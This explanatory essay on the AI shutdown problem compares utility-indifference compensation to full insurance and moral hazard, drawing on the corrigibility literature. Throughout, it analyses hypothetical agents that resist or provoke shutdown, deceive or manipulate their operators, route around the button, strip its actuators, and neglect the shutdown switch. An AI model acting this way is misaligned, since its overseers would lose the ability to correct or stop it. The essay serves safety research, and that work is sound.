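# Indifference to shutdown as full insurance, and the moral hazard it creates

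## The shutdown problem and the insurance problem

The shutdown problem is how to design a useful artificial agent that stops when someone presses its shutdown button and tries neither to prevent nor to cause the press. It is a simple case of corrigibility, the wider AI safety problem of how to build a system that lets its makers correct it. One proposed solution, utility indifference, compensates the agent for stopping. The designer arranges the agent's goals so that a press brings enough extra utility (the quantity the agent tries to maximise) to make up for everything the agent loses by stopping. The agent then gains nothing by guarding against the button.

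An owner with full insurance is in a similar position. If the insurer covers the full value of whatever thieves take, a theft costs the owner nothing and a good lock is a waste of money. Economists call this weaker motive to take care moral hazard, and since the 1960s they have studied which contracts reduce it and which make it worse. Their work is relevant to the compensated agent because shutdown also depends on somebody making sure that the button works, the signal gets through, and the machines halt when they receive it.

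### A button and three steps

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) formalises the problem. It starts from the observation that an agent will usually get more of whatever it is trying to maximise by continuing to run, so being switched off counts as a loss for almost any goal. This hardly matters for a simple program, which can't do anything about it. It becomes a problem when an agent can disable the shutdown code, block the way to the button, talk the programmers out of pressing it, or build other agents that have no button. Even if the agent understands that its programmers meant to give it some other goal, it will still judge a change of goal by the goal it has now.

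Their model reduces this to three steps. First, the agent takes an action from a finite list. Next, the programmers either press the button or leave it alone, and the agent observes which. Finally, the agent takes a last action, and shutting down is one of the options. The agent plans ahead by working out what it would do at the last step in each case, then picks the first action with the highest expected utility given those later choices.

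The first action can change the probability of a press, q. An action that alarms the programmers raises q, and one that soothes or deceives them lowers it.

The agent's goals are built from two utility functions. Task utility, U_N, is the programmers' first attempt at writing down what they want done. Soares and colleagues don't trust it because it may be flawed; if it were certain to be right, nobody would need the button. Shutdown utility, U_S, rewards stopping properly after a press. Soares and colleagues assume that someone can write U_S down, though they admit that this is unrealistic. For example, an agent halfway through putting up a building might endanger people nearby if it let go of its heavy machinery the instant the button was pressed, and might take days to dismantle everything if it tried to leave the site as it found it.

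Each first action a then has two values attached to it. The task utility that the agent can expect from a, given that no press follows, is v_N(a). The shutdown utility that it can expect from a, given that a press does follow, is v_S(a). If the designer just tells the agent to maximise U_N without a press and U_S after one, then

expected utility of a = (1 − q) × v_N(a) + q × v_S(a),

where q itself depends on a.

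The simplest case is an agent that maximises only task utility. Pressing the shutdown button stops it with the task unfinished, so the outcome after a press is worth less to it than the outcome without one. The agent therefore gains by lowering q whenever doing so sacrifices little task utility.

*A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, an online explainer of the 2015 paper, illustrates the point with a gambler who wins either $100 or $10 on a coin toss, which is worth $55 on average. The casino offers to raise the chance of the top prize to three in four if the gambler accepts $90 instead of $100. The gambler should agree, because the bet is then worth $70. If both outcomes paid $100, the gambler should refuse a similar offer. Raising the chance of one outcome to three in four while cutting the other prize to $90 would reduce the bet's value from $100 to $97.50. The gambler has no reason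 to pay to shift the odds between two equal prizes. This follows from how expected value works and isn't specific to shutdown buttons or AI.

The agent's behavior depends heavily on how much it values being shut down, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the agent's ordinary plan has a task value of 10 and leaves a 50% chance that the programmers press the shutdown button. By giving up 1 unit of task value, the agent can distract them and reduce that chance to 10%. If a proper shutdown is worth 4, the ordinary plan has an expected value of 7 and the distraction 8.5, so the agent distracts them. If shutdown is worth 16, the agent instead provokes the programmers into pressing the button. The ordinary plan is then worth 13, while giving up 1 unit of task value to raise the chance of a press to 90% is worth 15.3. The agent leaves the button alone only when shutdown is worth about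 as much as carrying on. If shutdown is worth 10, for example, the ordinary plan is better than either distracting or provoking the programmers.

Soares and colleagues prove the general version. Even if a given act of tampering loses the agent some utility, a low enough value of shutdown makes it worthwhile to prevent the button press, and a high enough value makes it worthwhile to cause it. They consider an over-rewarded shutdown potentially very dangerous, because an agent that cannot reach its own button might do deliberate harm to get someone else to push it. In the example, the agent has no reason to tamper if the shutdown value is between 7.75 and 10.25. This range shrinks as tampering loses the agent less utility, and a very capable agent may lose very little.

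The paper considers penalising tampering and rejects the idea. If an agent has a reason to mislead its programmers, a penalty for "deception" gives it a reason to look for ways of misleading them that the definition doesn't cover. Even if it finds none, the programmers have still built an agent that searches for ways to mislead them. The paper compares this to fixing a toaster that burns the bread by adding a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil. It favours a design in which the incentive never arises. Compensation is an attempt at such a design, since it keeps the two outcomes equally valuable whatever the agent does first.

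They set down five requirements for such a design, which in plain words are these:

1. After a press, the agent shuts down.
2. The agent has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. The agent has no incentive to press the button itself, or to get anyone else to press it.
4. The agent builds sub-agents and successors only insofar as these obey the shutdown signal too.
5. In everything else, the agent maximises task utility.

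A sub-agent is any program, machine or successor that the agent builds or runs. The other requirements on the list cover what the agent should do or refrain from doing about the button, but the one about sub-agents involves upkeep. As the agent grows and delegates, it should keep itself and its sub-agents stoppable. Under the paper's broader account of corrigibility, a corrigible system should also tend to repair its safety measures when they break, or at least tell the programmers. In this report, "the switch" means everything that has to be in order for a shutdown to work: the overseer's information, the button, the signal path, the stopping routine and the stoppability of sub-agents.

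Soares and colleagues knew of no design that met all five requirements, and they close by asking how much time and effort an agent should be willing to spend on preserving its shutdown behaviour. They point out that "as much as it takes" is a bad answer, since an agent with that instruction might use up valuable resources checking and rechecking that it can still stop. The right amount of care is more than zero but limited, and insurance economists have the same question about how much care a policyholder should take with locks.

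### Insurance and the motive for care

An insurance contract moves a risk from one party to another for a price, called the premium. The *Glossary of Insurance Terms* from the NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, defines the premium as a charge "reflecting expectation of loss". If the insured person suffers a loss, L, the insurer pays an indemnity, I. Under full cover, I equals L. People buy insurance because they are risk-averse, meaning they prefer a certain sum to a gamble with the same average payoff.

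Insurance contracts often pay less than the whole loss. The two standard ways to do this are a deductible, where the insured person bears a fixed amount of each loss, and coinsurance, where the insured person bears a fixed share of it. (This is what coinsurance means in medical insurance. In property insurance, according to the NAIC glossary, a coinsurance clause makes owners who buy too little cover bear more of any loss.) On a loss of $1,000, the insurer pays $800 under either a $200 deductible or a 20 per cent coinsurance share. On a loss of $5,000, it pays $4,800 under the deductible and $4,000 under coinsurance.

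Insurers would like to cover events that customers can't influence, but customers usually can. Carelessness, for example, makes fires more likely. The insurance trade was calling this problem "moral hazard" by the late nineteenth century, and the phrase implied suspicion of the customer's character. Some of that suspicion remains in the NAIC glossary, which defines moral hazard as "personality characteristics that increase probability of losses". The example that follows doesn't fit the definition very well, because it describes someone who neglects insured property knowing that the insurance company will replace it. Anyone who understands the policy might do that, whatever their personality.

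Economists took up the subject through medical insurance. In a 1963 article on uncertainty and medical care, Kenneth Arrow considered why the market failed to offer complete cover, leaving many medical services and many people uninsured. Mark Pauly answered in a short 1968 comment that complete cover may not be worth having. People with insurance use more care, and everyone who buys the insurance pays for the extra care through higher premiums. He called this response a result "not of moral perfidy, but of rational economic behavior", in a passage reproduced in *The Economics of Moral Hazard*, a short history by Penn LDI, the health economics institute where he later worked. In the comment itself, which Cambridge University Press put online as *The economics of moral hazard* (2010), he wrote that someone whose insurance pays every bill demands medical care "as though it had a zero price".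 Arrow conceded in his reply that the case for complete insurance no longer holds once insurance affects how much care people use.

Pauly's reasoning about patients who consume more treatment also applies to owners who leave doors unlocked. In *Optimal Insurance Contracts under Moral Hazard*, a survey of the theory, Parra and Winter (2023) treat both as moral hazard and separate them by timing. Insured people take too few precautions before a loss and spend too freely on putting it right afterwards. They take too few precautions because they bear the whole cost of each one, while part of the benefit goes to the insurer. Without insurance, they would get all of the benefit and would take the right amount of care.

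Moral hazard therefore doesn't require bad character. It concerns what an ordinary, sensible customer does after the contract begins, when the insurer can't see it. If some customers are careless by nature and know it when they sign, economists call the problem adverse selection, which concerns what the customer knows beforehand. Parra and Winter note that moral hazard would disappear if a policy could spell out every precaution in every circumstance and a court could enforce it. Policies can require fire extinguishers and inspections, but they can't specify how much attention a driver pays to the road.

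### The model of care

Arnott and Stiglitz (1988), in *The Basic Analytics of Moral Hazard*, boil the matter down to one equation. A person chooses an amount of effort, e, to spend on avoiding a loss. The probability of the loss, p(e), falls as effort rises, and each further unit of effort does less than the one before. The insurer can see whether the loss has happened but not how much effort went into avoiding it, so the terms of the policy can't depend on e. Let W be the person's wealth after paying the premium, and u(·) the utility of having a given amount of wealth. If the same utility function applies with and without a loss, and effort counts in units of the discomfort it causes, then

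expected utility = (1 − p(e)) × u(W) + p(e) × u(W − L + I) − e.

The person adds effort as long as the next unit is worth more than it costs. The best positive amount of effort is where the two are equal:

(fall in p from one more unit of e) × [u(W) − u(W − L + I)] = 1.

The left side is the benefit of care and the right side its cost. The term in square brackets is the gap in utility between the state without a loss and the state with one, and it is the only place where the insurance policy enters. A larger indemnity narrows the gap, so the benefit of care falls, and so does care. At I = L the two states are identical, the gap is zero, and no reduction in p, however large, is worth any effort at all. In fact effort can reach zero sooner than that. Arnott and Stiglitz draw what they call a zero effort line, which marks the amount of insurance beyond which even the first, most productive unit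 of effort no longer pays. (The steady decline on the way there depends on effort entering the sum as a separate cost. Under more general preferences, they warn, effort may jump or even move the wrong way as the terms of the policy change. Full cover is simpler: with nothing at stake, there is nothing for costly effort to protect.)

Suppose an owner keeps $1,000 worth of tools in a workshop. The chance of a theft in a given year is 10 per cent without a good lock and 4 per cent with one. The lock costs $30 a year in money and bother. For simplicity, assume the owner values each dollar equally, although a real buyer of insurance would be risk-averse. Because the lock lowers the chance of a theft by 6 percentage points, it is worth 6 per cent of whatever the owner would lose in one.

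| Indemnity | Owner's own loss in a theft | Yearly benefit of the lock to the owner | Yearly cost of the lock | Does the owner buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000 | $60 | $30 | Yes |
| $400 | $600 | $36 | $30 | Yes |
| $800 | $200 | $12 | $30 | No |
| $1,000 | $0 | $0 | $30 | No |

The owner stops buying the lock when the indemnity passes $500, with half the loss still uncovered. This is a small example of the zero effort line. An insurer that offers full cover and expects no lock must charge $100 a year to break even. If the owner could commit to keeping the lock, the insurer could charge $40, and the owner would pay $70 in all, including the lock. The extra $30 the owner pays without that commitment benefits nobody, but once the owner has paid the premium for full cover, buying the lock would benefit only the insurer. Parra and Winter's survey shows that, for this kind of reason,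 the best contract under moral hazard never covers the whole loss.

A fully insured owner has no reason to break a lock that came free with the building, but won't pay for one or go out of their way to check it. If the indemnity exceeds the loss, say $1,200 for $1,000 worth of tools, a theft leaves the owner $200 better off, and leaving the door open becomes attractive. Insurers have good reason to cap the indemnity at the loss because, as Parra and Winter observe, the insured person may be able to cause a loss.

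The agent and its button follow the same pattern. Too little compensation gives the agent a reason to prevent the press, too much gives it a reason to cause the press, and exactly enough gives it no reason to do either. Soares and colleagues don't write about insurance, so this comparison applies the economists' model to their agent, but the match is close. The press corresponds to the theft, the utility the agent would lose by stopping corresponds to L, and the compensation corresponds to I. Utility indifference sets the compensation equal to the loss, so it corresponds to full cover.

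An insurer regrets that full cover removes the owner's reason to prevent thefts, whereas the designer of a shutdown button uses full cover to remove the agent's reason to prevent presses. Some of the moral hazard is therefore what the designer wants. But the utility gap that gave the agent a reason to fight the button may also have been its reason for doing other things that the designer would like it to keep doing. An owner chooses not only how well to lock the workshop but also how much to keep in it, which affects how bad a theft is rather than how likely. An agent makes comparable choices that affect whether its new machines can receive the shutdown signal, whether its stopping routine still works, and whether its overseers know enough to press the button at the right time. If its designers compensate it in full for shutdown, it may stop looking after some of these things.

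## How compensation makes an agent indifferent to shutdown

The simplest way to compensate an agent for shutting down is to fix the compensation in advance. After someone presses the shutdown button, the designer gives the agent a constant utility, c, if it shuts down properly and less if it does anything else. The agent therefore shuts down whatever the value of c. That value matters earlier, while the agent can still influence whether anyone presses the button.

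### Too small a payment, or too large

Soares and colleagues show this in two short theorems. Suppose the agent's ordinary plan, a, has task value v_N(a) and leaves a probability q of a press. By giving up an amount k of task value, the agent can lower that probability by d. Subtracting the expected utility of the ordinary plan from that of the alternative gives

gain from preventing a press = d × [v_N(a) − k − c] − (1 − q) × k.

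The part multiplied by d is what the agent gains by shifting some probability from stopping to carrying on. The part subtracted is the task value it gives up in cases where nobody would have pressed anyway. Each unit taken off c adds d to the gain, so a small enough payment makes prevention worthwhile. That is Theorem 1. Theorem 2 is its mirror image. If the agent gives up k to raise the probability of a press by d, then

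gain from causing a press = d × [c − (v_N(a) − k)] − (1 − q) × k,

and a large enough payment makes this positive.

Setting each gain to zero gives the limits 7.75 and 10.25 in the earlier example. As k approaches zero, both limits converge to v_N(a).

In insurance terms, too small a payment leaves the agent under-insured, and too large a payment over-insures it.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) doubts that an advanced agent would reason like this. He examines a more general theorem that Elliott Thornley published in 2024. Thornley's agent reliably prevents the button press if it prefers the outcome it expects without one, and reliably causes the press if it prefers the outcome it expects afterwards. The proof assumes that the agent cares only about the consequences of tampering, not about tampering itself. Thorstad objects that a request to stop is evidence that carrying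 on may end in disaster, and that an agent that respects people's wishes will also care whether it has defied them. Thorstad's dog, for example, would rather eat something it has found on a walk, but drops it when told to. An agent like that might not need compensation for being shut down.

Thorstad's argument depends on the agent's values being roughly right, but a shutdown button is there for agents whose values have gone wrong. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) studies agents that treat human instructions as evidence about what people want, and supposes that the programmers get a sign wrong in the agent's reward function one time in ten. The faulty agent ignores an order to stop because, whatever it concludes about the human's wishes, its reward function still gives carrying on a higher value. In Carey's game, the human loses 50 units this way in 5 per cent of plays,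 or 2.5 on average, and even the best play brings in only 2. Compensation is meant to work even when the agent's values are wrong.

In the same game, Carey tries a large fixed reward for shutting down. The faulty agent now shuts down, but so does the sound one, because it also gets more reward by stopping than by working, and the human gets nothing from either.

Compensation that initially makes an agent indifferent to shutdown can later become too small or too large. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that wins the lottery. It now expects to achieve far more than before, so the old compensation no longer makes up for stopping, and the agent has a reason to prevent the press. If its prospects collapse instead, the old compensation is worth more than continuing, and the agent has a reason to cause the press. The table continues the earlier example with c fixed at 10. As before, distracting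 or provoking the programmers reduces task value by 1 unit and changes the probability of a press from 50% to 10% or 90%, respectively.

| Task value of ordinary plan | Expected utility: ordinary plan | Expected utility: distract | Expected utility: provoke | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | 27.1 | 11.9 | Distracts the programmers |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 | Leaves the button alone |
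| 2 | 6 | 1.9 | 9.1 | Provokes the programmers |

An owner who agreed a fixed sum with the insurer years ago has the same problem when the price of tools changes. *Utility indifference*, an article in the online reference work Arbital, points out that nobody can foresee the best plans an advanced agent will find, so the designer can't solve the problem by choosing the constant more carefully.

### Compensation that adjusts

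Soares and colleagues therefore let the payment vary with what the agent does. They add an amount f(a) to the shutdown utility and choose it so that, after any first action a, the agent expects the same utility with a press as without one:

v_S(a) + f(a) = v_N(a), and so f(a) = v_N(a) − v_S(a).

The compensation, f, is the sum of a bonus and a penalty. The bonus, v_N(a), gives the agent what it would have expected if nobody had pressed the button, which removes its reason to prevent a press. The penalty, −v_S(a), takes away what it expects to earn by shutting down, which removes its reason to cause a press. If carrying on is worth 30 and shutting down is worth 4, f is 26. If carrying on is worth only 2 and shutting down is still worth 4, f is −2, so the agent has to give back 2.

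The term f depends only on the agent's first action, so it is a constant by the time somebody presses the button. Adding the same constant to every remaining option doesn't change which of them is best, so the agent chooses its last action by shutdown utility alone. This is Theorem 3: after a press, the agent does whatever an agent with only the shutdown utility would do, so it obeys. Defining f in terms of v_S(a) is therefore not circular, even though v_S(a) depends on what the agent will do after a press and the agent's utility function contains f.

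Theorem 4 concerns the time before the press. Putting f into the expected utility of a first action gives

(1 − q) × v_N(a) + q × [v_S(a) + v_N(a) − v_S(a)] = v_N(a).

The probability q no longer appears. An agent that ranks its actions by v_N(a) alone will not give up any task value to make a press more or less likely. In the table's example, the ordinary plan is now worth 30, 10 or 2, depending on the row. Distracting or provoking the programmers is worth 1 less in every row, so the agent leaves them alone.

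Before any button press, the agent therefore chooses as if it had only the task utility and were certain that nobody would press the button, and it continues to do so if nobody does (Theorem 5). Nalisnick's lecture slides, *The Off-Switch Problem*, add that the agent is indifferent to shutdown when it picks its first action but prefers to shut down by the time it picks its second.

The agent may correctly predict that its shutdown button will be pressed and still plan as though it won't be. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, sets out the technique that Soares and colleagues adapted, and proves that an agent can lose a reward by planning this way. Suppose it can gain 5 units by acting today or 6 by waiting until tomorrow, and knows that its goals will change tonight. It waits, although by tomorrow it will no longer care about the 6 units and will never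 collect them.

The value v_N(a) is an average over only the cases in which nobody presses the button, so the agent can raise it by arranging a press in the bad cases, as Soares and colleagues show with a coin toss. Also, v_S(a) has dropped out of the sum along with q, so the agent won't give up any task value to make a shutdown go well (their Theorem 6).

Theorem 4 also doesn't stop the agent from changing the probability of a press when it benefits from doing so. In Carey's example, an agent receives as compensation whatever it would expect to earn after reaching the button, and it has the option of a detour. If the detour earns slightly less, the agent goes to the button and lets the human shut it down. If the detour earns slightly more, perhaps because the agent can put the button's parts to another use, it takes the detour and never receives the order. The formula for f has the same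 weakness, since it ranks the detour higher whenever the detour has the higher task value.

Carey also considers setting the payment equal to what the agent would earn by avoiding shutdown. This removes the advantage of the detour, but the agent then often values its options equally and has no basis for choosing between them, a problem Carey leaves unsolved. Letting the human break the ties would mean deferring to the human whenever the agent's actions could affect the chance of a shutdown, which defeats the purpose of building an autonomous agent.

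### From a detonator to corrective rewards

The idea goes back to Armstrong's 2010 technical report *Utility indifference*. In its example, a person is ready to set off explosives and destroy an AI at the slightest hint of defection. Before defecting, a capable AI would take control of the explosives or the person. Armstrong proposed changing the AI's utility function so that an explosion counts for as much as survival. If the AI still defected, it would probably ignore the explosives, because a simpler plan has fewer ways to fail.

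Armstrong attached the compensation to a chance event, such as a quantum measurement, one outcome of which sets off the explosives with very high probability. The compensation is calculated over all possible worlds that share one history up to that event. In the worlds with that outcome, the new utility is the old utility minus its average over those worlds, plus its average over the worlds with the other outcome. These two adjustments are the later bonus and penalty. Armstrong's agent needs no separate shutdown utility because the explosives stop it, whereas the agent of Soares and colleagues has to carry out its own shutdown and needs a reason to do it properly.

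Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, call an event "unriggable" if the agent can't change its odds. They prove that an agent given a constant reward whenever such an event happens will behave as if the event were impossible, whatever the size of the reward. In their example, an agent that receives the same reward whenever a coin lands heads, whatever it has staked, will bet on tails at any odds, just as it would if it were convinced the coin couldn't land heads. The size of the reward becomes critical only when the agent can influence the event, which is also when insurance creates moral hazard.

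Armstrong's later versions keep the element of chance. In the 2015 paper, pressing the button sends a signal down a wire, where a random event very occasionally blocks it. The note *Indifference utility functions*, which spells out the method for an agent whose goals change when the button is pressed, compares a press that works with one that fails. Soares and colleagues instead compare pressing the button with not pressing it. The difference matters because whether the button is pressed depends on people, whom the agent can influence, and on whatever might lead them to press it.

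Compensation changes what the agent values and leaves its beliefs alone. In the 2015 paper, Armstrong rejects the alternative of making the agent believe that nobody will ever press the button, because "nobody will press the button" is hard to define in basic terms and because planting a false belief in a very capable system could have unpredictable effects. In the discussion under Armstrong's post *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, one commenter notes that the agent behaves much the same either way. Compensation covers only the event that the designer wrote into it, so an AI that ignores the explosives may still worry that the observer will call the power plant to have its electricity cut off. The commenter concludes that the AI would go on appearing cooperative until it could survive every other countermeasure. Armstrong replies that indifference might still make some difference,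 perhaps by buying time while the AI deals with the other countermeasures.

Armstrong (2017), in *Indifference and compensatory rewards*, brings these methods under one description. To keep an agent from resisting or causing a change in its goals, the designer pays it the difference between the reward it expected under the old goals and the reward it expects under the new ones, both by its own estimate. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this payment a corrective reward. Suppose an agent pursues reward R by following policy π (a rule for choosing actions) until time t, and afterwards pursues reward R′ by policy π′. Their Definition 15 sets the payment, made just after t, at

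C = W(π, R) − W(π′, R′),

where W is the agent's estimate of its future reward, given everything that has happened so far. Definition 16 applies this to an agent that maximises expected reward. The amount added is then the most it could have earned under R, and the amount subtracted is what it will actually earn under R′. If R is the task and R′ is shutting down, these are again the bonus and the penalty.

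By Theorem 17, such an agent acts optimally for R up to time t and optimally for R′ afterwards. After the change, the agent has already received C, so it has only R′ left to pursue. Before the change, the reward it expects from R′ is cancelled by the same amount subtracted in C, which leaves the most it could earn under R. The theorem assumes that the change comes at a fixed time, so there is no probability of a press for the agent to manipulate. Theorem 4 of Soares and colleagues covers the case where there is one.

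Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate their methods with a robot at a concert. Early in the evening, its job is to give wristbands at the door to people who are old enough to drink. Later it works at the bar, where it earns 1 point for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. Half the people are under age, and a person's looks correctly indicate whether they are old enough two times in three. A human checks one person in a hundred, corrects any mistake and docks the robot a point for it. The robot gives a wristband to everybody, because that earns it an average of 0.99 points per person over the evening, compared with about 0.50 for giving them only to people who look old enough.

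With a corrective reward between the two jobs, the robot gains nothing at the door from the drinks it will sell later, so only the penalties affect its choice there. These average 1 point per 300 people if it goes by looks and 1 per 200 if it hands out wristbands freely. It therefore goes by looks, and at the bar it still serves everyone who has a wristband. The arrangement is fragile because, as Armstrong and O'Rourke point out, an agent would neither gain nor lose by deleting the corrective reward. They suggest leaving a small part of the new reward uncancelled to make the arrangement more stable.

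### How far the insurance comparison goes

None of these papers uses an insurance model, but their formulas fit one closely:

| Insurance | Shutdown |
|---|---|
| Insured owner | Agent |
| Insurer | Designer |
| Theft, with probability p | Press, with probability q |
| Owner's position without a theft | Task utility, v_N(a) |
| Owner's position after a theft, before any payment | Shutdown utility, v_S(a) |
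| Loss, L | Lost task utility, less any shutdown utility: v_N(a) − v_S(a) |
| Indemnity, I | Compensation, f(a) |
| Full cover, I = L | Utility indifference |
| Effort to prevent a theft | Effort to prevent a press |
| Premium | None |

The penalty term also has a counterpart in car insurance. If the owner of a wrecked car keeps the wreck, the insurer deducts its scrap value from the payout. In the same way, f deducts what the agent still gets from shutting down.

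In Arnott and Stiglitz's model, a utility gap motivates care. For the agent, that gap is v_N(a) − [v_S(a) + f(a)], which is zero. Theorem 4 is therefore the same result as the one about the fully insured owner and the lock, with a press in place of a theft.

The comparison breaks down over the premium. The agent pays nothing for its cover, and charging it would either do nothing or do harm. A fixed premium, taken off every outcome alike, would leave all its choices as they were. A premium that reflected the risk of each action would undo the whole scheme, although Soares and colleagues don't discuss this. The break-even charge for action a is q × f(a), and

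v_N(a) − q × f(a) = (1 − q) × v_N(a) + q × v_S(a),

which is the expected utility of an agent with no compensation at all. It would again have every reason to fight the button. An insurer may well offer a discount to customers who make a claim less likely, but a designer who did the same would be paying the agent to prevent its own shutdown.

Risk aversion plays no part here, though it is the usual reason for buying insurance. The agent maximises expected utility, and its utility function already reflects any dislike of gambling with money or materials. The compensation f therefore only has to make the expected utility of shutting down equal to that of carrying on. Suppose carrying on is worth 10, and shutting down will turn out to be worth either 0 or 8, with equal chances. Shutting down is worth 4 on average, so f is 6, and the agent ends up with either 6 or 14. A risk-averse owner would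 hardly consider this full cover, but the agent is indifferent because both options average 10.

The insurer also pays claims with its own money, while the designer only changes numbers in a utility function, so generous compensation can't bankrupt anybody. The limit on compensation is a mathematical condition in Armstrong's 2015 paper that the utility the agent can produce must be bounded.

The insurer can't see how much care the owner takes, so the indemnity can't depend on it. The agent's compensation does vary with its action, because the agent calculates f for each action from its own estimates. The agent's lack of care comes instead from the formula, which compensates every loss in full, including losses the agent knows it could have avoided.

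The most important difference is still that the insurer wants the customer to make an effort to prevent the loss, while the designer wants the agent to make no effort to prevent shutdown. Going without the lock wasted money, but nothing is wasted when a compensated agent doesn't bother to distract its programmers. The insurer also wants fewer thefts, whereas the designer wants the overseers to press the button whenever they judge that they should, however often that is.

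*Human Control* (2023), a paper by Carey and Everitt, sets out conditions under which utility indifference gives people effective control over shutdown. The human must be vigilant and must still be able to shut down the agent and all its sub-agents, whatever the agent has already done. The agent must treat every instruction as possible and must lose nothing by being cautious. The proof assumes these conditions, and the compensation gives the agent no reason to bring them about.

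## What a compensated agent neglects

A lock or an alarm makes a theft less likely, while a steel cabinet bolted to the floor limits what thieves can take once they are inside. Ehrlich and Becker (1972), in *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection*, brought this distinction into economics. They called care that lowers the probability of a loss "self-protection" and care that lowers its size "self-insurance". "Prevention" and "loss reduction" are plainer names, and they avoid confusion, because people who say they "self-insure" usually mean that they have no policy and would pay for any damage themselves.

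*The economics of self-protection* (Peter, 2024) surveys half a century of work on prevention, with examples including burglar alarms, vaccination and blind-spot monitors in cars. Seat belts and fire extinguishers belong under loss reduction because they don't prevent crashes or fires.

### Full cover removes both motives

Insurance can weaken both kinds of care. Ehrlich and Becker, in a passage quoted on the blog Healthcare Economist, explain that insurance usually discourages prevention that the insurer can't observe, because the main effect of insurance is "to narrow the differences between incomes in different states".

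Full insurance discourages loss reduction in the same way if the insurer pays for the actual loss. Suppose a steel cabinet costs the workshop owner $30 a year and cuts the value of the tools a thief can take from $1,000 to $400. With a 10 per cent chance of a theft each year, the cabinet saves $60 a year on average, so an uninsured owner should buy it. A fully insured owner receives $1,000 after a theft without the cabinet and $400 after a theft with it. Both payments cover the whole loss, so the $60 saving goes to the insurer.

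Both effects come from one expression:

owner's average uncovered loss = p × (L − I).

Prevention lowers p and loss reduction lowers L. If the insurer sets I equal to L, whatever L turns out to be, the expression is zero and the owner gains nothing by lowering either p or L.

The agent's loss from shutdown is v_N(a) − v_S(a). Prevention means keeping the button unpressed, for example by deceiving the programmers. Loss reduction means raising v_S(a), for example by making sure that the agent's machines will halt safely. An insurer would like the owner to do both. The designer wants only loss reduction from the agent, but the compensation f(a) covers the whole loss and so removes the motive for both.

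### No cost is too small

Soares and colleagues prove this as their Theorem 6. Suppose the agent can choose between a careful first action and a careless one. The careless action has a slightly higher task value, and the careful action leads to a better shutdown:

ε = v_N(careless) − v_N(careful) > 0

δ = v_S(careful) − v_S(careless) > 0

The agent chooses the careless action however small ε is and however large δ is. By Theorem 4, the expected utility of each action is its task value. The damage to shutdown, δ, therefore does not affect the choice, and the careless action's expected utility is higher by ε.

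When somebody presses the button, a careless agent gets δ less from shutting down, but the penalty in f(a) is also smaller by δ, which cancels the loss. The bonus is larger by ε, so the agent ends up with ε more than a careful one, even though the shutdown goes badly.

Soares and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an agent starting a construction project. The agent has to write the software that will control all the heavy machinery. It could include a feature that safely halts the machines when somebody presses the button, but that would take a little time and computing power that the agent could spend on construction, so it leaves the feature out. The programmers can't correct this by increasing the penalty for runaway machinery in the shutdown utility, because the compensation grows with the penalty.

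The neglect follows from the designers' fifth requirement, that the agent maximise task utility in everything apart from the button. An agent that did so would always take the extra ε. Soares and colleagues conclude that this requirement conflicts with the requirement that the agent build only stoppable sub-agents. They also think the flaw will be hard to remove, because compensating the agent for damage to its own shutdown seems central to how the method works.

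In an example with invented numbers, an agent has a task worth 100. Keeping the switch in order lowers its score by 1, and there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody presses the button. A clean stop scores 0 and a failed stop scores −200. The agent always stops cleanly if it maintains the switch, but the stop fails half the time if it doesn't.

| | With upkeep | Without upkeep |
|---|---|---|
| Task utility if nobody presses, v_N | 99 | 100 |
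| Expected shutdown utility after a press, v_S | 0 | −100 |
| Compensation, f = v_N − v_S | 99 | 200 |
| Expected utility with compensation | 99 | 100 |
| Expected utility without compensation | 89.1 | 80 |

The compensated agent neglects the switch to save 1 unit. If the designer makes a failed stop ten thousand times worse, at −2,000,000, then v_S without upkeep falls to −1,000,000, but the compensation f rises to 1,000,100. The agent still compares 99 with upkeep to 100 without it, so it still neglects the switch.

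Without compensation, the agent gets a utility of 99 from carrying on and 0 from stopping. This gap gives it a reason to maintain the switch, since upkeep raises its expected utility from 80 to 89.1, but also a reason to keep the button from being used.

Compensation also slightly increases the agent's loss from upkeep. Peter's survey includes a model in which people pay for prevention only if things turn out well, like clients whose lawyer collects a fee only after winning. Similarly, upkeep lowers task value by 1 unit, but this matters to an uncompensated agent only if nobody presses the shutdown button, so its average loss is 0.9, against an average benefit of 10 from better shutdowns. A compensated agent loses the full 1 unit whether or not the button is pressed, because its compensation after a press also depends on task value, and it gets none of the benefit.

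Once somebody has pressed the button, the agent prefers a successful stop to a failed one. In the example without upkeep, it ends up with 200 if the stop succeeds and 0 if it fails, so it tries as hard as it can to stop cleanly. An observer who tested its willingness to obey would find nothing wrong. But by then the agent can only use whatever equipment its earlier choices have left it.

### The parts of the switch

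The agent ranks its actions by task value alone, so it maintains the parts of the switch that the task needs when nobody presses. It lets other parts decay if upkeep takes effort, and it strips any part whose materials, memory or computing time would be more useful elsewhere.

A shutdown button is useful only if the overseer knows when to press it. A compensated agent has no reason to keep a log or report a fault if this would only help the overseer decide whether to shut it down. It may also gain by misleading the overseer. In an appendix to *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt describe an agent that can manipulate its operator before the operator decides whether to request a shutdown. The operator wants a shutdown half the time and, if not manipulated, asks for one exactly when they want it. After manipulation, the operator may fail to ask. Manipulation also increases the agent's task reward.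 With utility indifference, the agent manipulates the operator and then obeys the instruction it receives. The operator's average utility is −¼, so they would have done no worse with a machine that always shut down.

Theorem 4 doesn't rule out manipulating the operator, because the agent loses no task value by doing so. Carey and Everitt's main example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking for as long as possible. Whatever holds a user's attention may also make it harder for the user to judge when to stop.

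The button and the signal path are physical equipment, and an agent may find other uses for them. The agent in Carey's example takes its detour around the button for a trivial gain, leaving the human with no instructions that have positive expected value. Carey adds that the same game can describe an agent deciding whether to remove the actuators it would use to shut itself down. The agent therefore has no motive to maintain this equipment, and it has a motive to strip it whenever the parts are worth more than the work of removing them.

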